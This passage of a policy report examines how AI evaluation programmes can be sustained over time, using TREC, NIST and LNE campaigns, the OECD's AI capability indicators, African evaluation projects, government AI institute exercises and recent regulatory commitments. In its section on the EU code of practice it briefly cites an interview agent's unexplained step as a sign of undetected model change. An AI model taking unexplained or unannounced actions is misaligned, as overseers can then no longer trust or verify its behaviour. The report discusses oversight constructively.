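TREC needs little computing power because participants run their own systems, but NIST has to trust them to follow the rules. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers haven't seen. This gives NIST more control but requires more equipment and developers who are willing to hand over their software.

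NIST's new AI testing programme also keeps its test data private. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will protect the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

### What TREC measured over the years

NIST's *About TREC* says that search systems became about twice as effective in the programme's first six years. The questions changed from year to year, so raw scores alone couldn't show this. In 1997 Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 collection and found that most systems had improved significantly. Their own system, SMART, had improved by 20% to 25% a year on average. They could do this because the old collection was still available.

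By 2000 TREC had ended both of its original tasks. It later covered subjects such as spam, genomics and legal documents, and Soboroff's timeline in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* shows tracks in every year up to 2020. This variety probably kept researchers interested, but it also means that no single trend spans TREC's whole history. A programme could keep a small set of core tests to track a long trend and change the rest to hold researchers' interest.

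TREC also struggled to keep up with industry. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, credited it with reviving research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when companies were using much larger collections than TREC's. An AI programme could have the same problem if it can't afford the long, expensive tasks that companies use to test their newest models.

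### What kept TREC going, and what it was worth

TREC cost NIST and its partners $29.0 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. Soboroff explains that NIST could cover a cost too large for individual research teams, and everyone could share the benefits. It had its own legal authorisation and annual funding, as Voorhees points out in *TREC*. But annual funding can change every year, so it is less secure than a multi-year commitment.

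The Defense Department co-sponsored TREC with NIST, and universities built many of the document collections. The researcher Bill Hersh won a separate government grant to pay expert assessors for the genomics track. TREC could therefore add specialist tests without NIST employing every kind of specialist.

NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues to estimate what the programme was worth. They asked researchers to put a value on its data, methods and workshops, and received 404 replies, 93 of them from the United States. They based their estimate on US organisations. The companies that replied accounted for 58% of US companies' spending on search research in 2008.

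Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar spent on TREC returned $3.35 in benefits, counting only the organisations that replied, or $5.07 if similar organisations that had not replied were included. Both figures discount costs and benefits by 7% a year.

These estimates come from people who liked and used TREC. More than 95% of the US respondents had used its test collections, and people may overvalue something they don't have to pay for in full. But the calculation leaves out time saved by search engine users, so the total benefit could be higher.

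The study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from repeating the tests. Among people who had used the test collections, 85% called them very important to their research, compared with 55% for the workshops. A single large release of data might have provided some of the same benefit, though the annual rounds also produced new collections and a chance to fix faults in the old ones.

### Campaigns that lasted and campaigns that ended

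NIST and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national measurement and testing laboratory, have run many other evaluation campaigns, in which an organiser tests several systems on a common task. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro list these campaigns in a chapter for the OECD. The table shows some of the longer and shorter ones.

| Campaign | Organiser | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
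| Speaker recognition | NIST | 1996–2021 |
| Machine translation | NIST | 2001–2015 |
| Video search (TRECVID) | NIST | From 2001, still running when the list appeared |
| Broadcast news speech recognition | NIST | 1996–1999 |
| Question answering (QUAERO) | LNE | 2008–2014 |
| Speaker and face recognition on television (REPERE) | LNE | 2010–2014 |
| Speaker verification for criminal investigations (VOXCRIM) | LNE | 2017–2022 |
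| Assistive robots (HEART-MET) | LNE | 2020–2023 |

None of the LNE campaigns on the list lasted more than about six years. Some were part of a larger project, such as METRICS, which included HEART-MET and three other robotics competitions with the same dates. LNE kept its testing expertise when these campaigns ended, but readers could no longer follow the same task.

The dates don't show whether successive rounds were comparable. Messina and colleagues report that some recurring competitions are deliberately made harder each time. Scores from those competitions would have to be put on a common scale before they could show a trend.

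Messina and colleagues also compared eight NIST and LNE campaigns with 36 AI benchmarks. The campaigns used more realistic tasks, but the benchmarks were more often automated, reliable and exactly reproducible. They suggest this is because many campaigns served a particular sponsor's needs. *Evaluation campaigns* (Avrin, 2023) defines a benchmarking campaign as a comparison of systems at a given time and place. A permanent laboratory can therefore still produce a series of one-off evaluations.

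Funding also affects which tasks get tested. Messina and colleagues say that companies usually pay for evaluations only once a technology is somewhat mature and has some commercial potential. A programme that relies on these sponsors may have no early results to show how a new ability developed.

Poor planning can end a campaign too. Topic Detection and Tracking, a NIST campaign on following news stories, stopped after three iterations. Its central concepts were vague, and its goals were too ambitious for the technology of the time. Messina and colleagues recommend starting from what systems can already do and adding related tasks gradually.

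Face recognition is a good example of what repeated tests can establish. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to find a person in its database in about 0.2% of searches, down from about 4% in 2014. Messina and colleagues later put the success rate above 99% and noted that algorithms had beaten humans under some conditions. But their main example used well-lit television footage, so the figure doesn't apply to every security camera.

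### The OECD's indicators and the missing update

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators have an institutional home, which many evaluations lack, but the OECD seems to have fallen behind on its plans for updating them. It released the beta version on 3 June 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts.

The nine OECD indicators cover three broad areas:

- **The physical world:** vision, handling objects, and the intelligence of robots.
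- **Communication:** using language and dealing with other people.
- **Thinking:** creativity, solving problems, critical thinking (including awareness of one's own thinking), and memory (including learning and knowledge).

Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and level 5 covers everything humans can do in that area. To reach a level, AI has to reliably perform the abilities that level describes. The experts used test results where they could and their own judgement where no good test existed. They placed current AI between levels 2 and 3 across the nine scales.

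This design suits a long series because human abilities change slowly, so the OECD can replace the tests behind a scale without redefining its levels. But the levels are broad, so AI could improve a lot without moving up a level. The results may also depend on which experts are on the panel, as the OECD found with its earlier ratings of literacy and numeracy.

OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* says the experts finished their ratings in November 2024, seven months before the release. The OECD planned to develop a method for updating the ratings by the end of 2025 and carry out the first update at the start of 2026. It also planned to start a monthly survey of experts in 2026 and, in 2027, to begin developing tests for abilities that existing tests don't cover.

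In early 2026, the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still described the indicators as a beta version and listed keeping them up to date as a priority for the year. By June, the project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed different occupations are to AI but no new ratings, and the OECD doesn't seem to have published any since.

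The existing ratings are therefore two years old. In January 2026 METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the length would have grown almost 50-fold since the OECD's experts finished their work.

Old ratings can also affect other statistics. The OECD exposure measure compares current AI's abilities with the requirements of different jobs. If it still uses the 2024 ratings, it probably understates how close AI is to meeting those requirements. The OECD should give the date of the ratings next to every result that depends on them.

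### Twelve African projects and three joint exercises

Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects that ran between 2022 and 2025. Ten tested models or benchmarks, and two reviewed existing tests or research. For each project, they recorded who designed the evaluation and who controlled the infrastructure, meaning the computers, data, money and access to models.

All twelve relied on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a set of tests in 17 African languages, used five short-term sources of funding or computing. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, relied on credits from two companies. It also has a smaller version that others can run more cheaply.

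No project is documented as having had all three of dedicated computers, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in two of the projects, had the team and the mandate, but no public record shows that it had its own computers for testing.

Adan and colleagues also read the published terms of the programmes that supplied these resources. None of them offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Research credits from Amazon's cloud service, for example, last 12 months, after which researchers have to compete for more. An assessment programme with quarterly rounds would have to reapply after every four rounds. None of the commercial programmes published its rules on what researchers could publish.

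Short projects can still be independent. A South African team that built SAfriSenti, a collection of social media posts for testing language models, used university computers and paid for extra cloud services. It had no outside funding, so volunteers labelled the posts. Adan and colleagues gave the team one of only two "high" ratings for independence. The other went to Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of grant-funded time on powerful processors to study speech recognition.

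Adan and colleagues never rated an evaluation's independence above "partial" when African researchers designed it but did not control its infrastructure, partly because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They also counted a grant as under the evaluator's control until it ended, so a high rating doesn't mean that a project could continue after its grant.

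To find out whether the same thing happened outside Africa, they examined three joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who led it | Kenya's recorded role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | One model on three benchmarks | US, UK and Singapore | None by name |
| February 2025 | Safety in ten languages, and cyber security | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cyber security) | Checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili |
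| July 2025 | Agents' handling of private data, fraud and cyber attacks | Singapore (private data and fraud), UK (cyber attacks) | Wrote ten fraud and phishing tasks, translated tests, and checked and analysed results |

Institutes that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya contributed more to the design of the third exercise than the second, but there is no record that it ran a model in either. The same is true of Canada, so a country's income can't fully explain the difference.

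Control over the tests matters when something goes wrong. In the third exercise, automatic graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the grader. Disagreement was usually highest for answers in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers could spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but they had no documented right to change the grader and rerun the test.

The exercises helped the institutes improve their methods, but they don't form a series. The tests differed between exercises, so the results can't show whether models became safer between November 2024 and July 2025. The US did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues had found no later published one by October 2026.

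The study has important limits because it relies on public documents. Official reports may describe the leaders' work in more detail than anyone else's, and an institute may have run tests that nobody recorded. The documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. Sharing the work might have been more efficient than having every institute run the models.

The twelve projects aren't a representative sample, and the study has no comparison group of projects from outside Africa. Three researchers coded each case separately and then agreed on an answer, but they didn't publish how often they had first disagreed. The study is good evidence that these projects had no documented way to continue, but it can't show that this is more common in Africa than in other places.

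Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests have direct access to models, lead at least one part and be free to publish. A repeated programme should also give participants the right to keep and rerun the tests they helped build. Otherwise, their part of the series will end if the lead institute loses interest.

### A duty to test once and a duty to repeat

A law or agreement can require plenty of testing without creating a useful series, as these examples show.

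| Duty | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- |
| Test each model before release | One set of results per model, possibly from different tests each time |
| Test again after a major change | A new result, but no warning of changes nobody announced |
| Report on risks every six months | A regular report, which may rely on old results |
| Repeat a fixed set of tests every six months, link any new version to the old one, and publish the results | A series that readers can follow |

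The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to carry out a full risk assessment before they release such a model, and to run lighter tests at set points, which can depend on time, training compute or stages of development.

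The code also asks companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip an update in some cases, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. Companies therefore have to review the risks repeatedly, but they can do so without repeating the same tests. The full reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not be able to follow a trend even if the companies measure one.

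The exception for unchanged models also assumes that a company can tell when nothing has changed. The interview agent's unexplained step in late May suggests that this isn't always true. Running a short, fixed set of tests would give better evidence that a model is unchanged than finding no entry in the company's change log.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary and, despite the name, cover AI in general. On 3 December the White House set deadlines for carrying them out, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

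Neither deadline in itself requires anyone to repeat a test. A company can meet the first by hiring an auditor once, and that auditor might check only whether the company follows its own procedures, without running a model. The standards due in January could go further by specifying how often auditors must return, which tests they must repeat and what they can publish.

Access alone doesn't guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure outside evaluators produce them now that important AI companies have promised access. In a repeated programme, an evaluator would need the same kind of access in every round. If it can see a model's reasoning in one round but only its final answers in the next, the results may not be comparable.

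### Who should run a programme

| Organisation | Independence | Access | Staying power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government institute | Independent of companies, but open to political pressure | Strong if the law requires companies to cooperate | Good while it has a budget and a mandate |
| AI company | Weak when it tests its own products | Best, including unreleased and retired models | Plenty of money, but free to drop a test |
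| Non-profit | Can be independent of companies and governments | Often depends on companies' goodwill | Depends on its donors |
| University | Academic freedom, but sometimes reliant on company credits | Often no better than a customer's | Weak when it relies on grants and students |

Government institutes are the strongest candidates to run a long series of assessments. Rowe and colleagues argue that shared tests benefit a whole industry, so no single company will pay as much for them as they are worth to everyone. A public body can pay for them and make the results available to all.

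The main objection to government testing is that politicians can change what an institute tests. According to a presentation by NIST (2026), one of its AI tasks is to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" evaluations related to national security. NIST also has to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Supporters can reply that elected leaders should have a say in how a public body spends its money. A reasonable compromise is to let them add tests but keep the core series unchanged for several years, under a committee that includes outsiders, as TREC's does.

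Government institutes also have to choose between voluntary and compulsory participation. NIST isn't a regulator, and TREC's participants were willing to discuss their failures openly. Companies might be less open with a body that could fine them. But NIST's new AI programme relies on volunteers, so a company can keep a weak model out of it. The timing of each phase also depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations take part. One solution is for a regulator to require companies to provide their models, while a separate institute runs the tests.

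Companies can reply that only they have the access needed to follow progress properly, because they can test unreleased models and keep old ones running for bridge runs. This is a good reason for them to keep their own series, but not for outsiders to rely on it. A company can change its tests or stop publishing the results, and nobody outside Google DeepMind can check its index. An auditor with the right to choose some old tests and rerun them would make a company's series much more credible.

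Non-profits can often start a series of assessments faster than governments, and they can study questions that neither governments nor companies want to ask. METR's record is encouraging, since it has published corrections and kept its old estimates public. But a non-profit that needs early access to models may hesitate to offend the companies that supply them. It could reduce this pressure by having several donors, publishing the terms of its access, and testing models after release as an ordinary customer.

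Universities are better suited to developing tests than to running them for ten years. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, paused adding new models to improve its measurements well before its planned two years were up. A university can argue that a permanent centre with its own staff would last longer than a grant. It can also leave the routine work to another institution. Glasgow, Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon universities built document collections for TREC, while NIST ran the annual cycle.

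TREC's division of labour would also work for AI. A public institute with its own budget could run the core series, and universities and non-profits could propose new tests and rerun a sample of the old ones. Companies would provide access under contracts that don't let them block results. If no government will pay, a non-profit with funding for at least three rounds is probably the best alternative.

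The institution running the programme should deposit encrypted copies of the items, protocols and raw outputs with a second institution. The two should agree on when the second can open the copies and who will then take over the tests. If the first institution closes, the second can continue the series.
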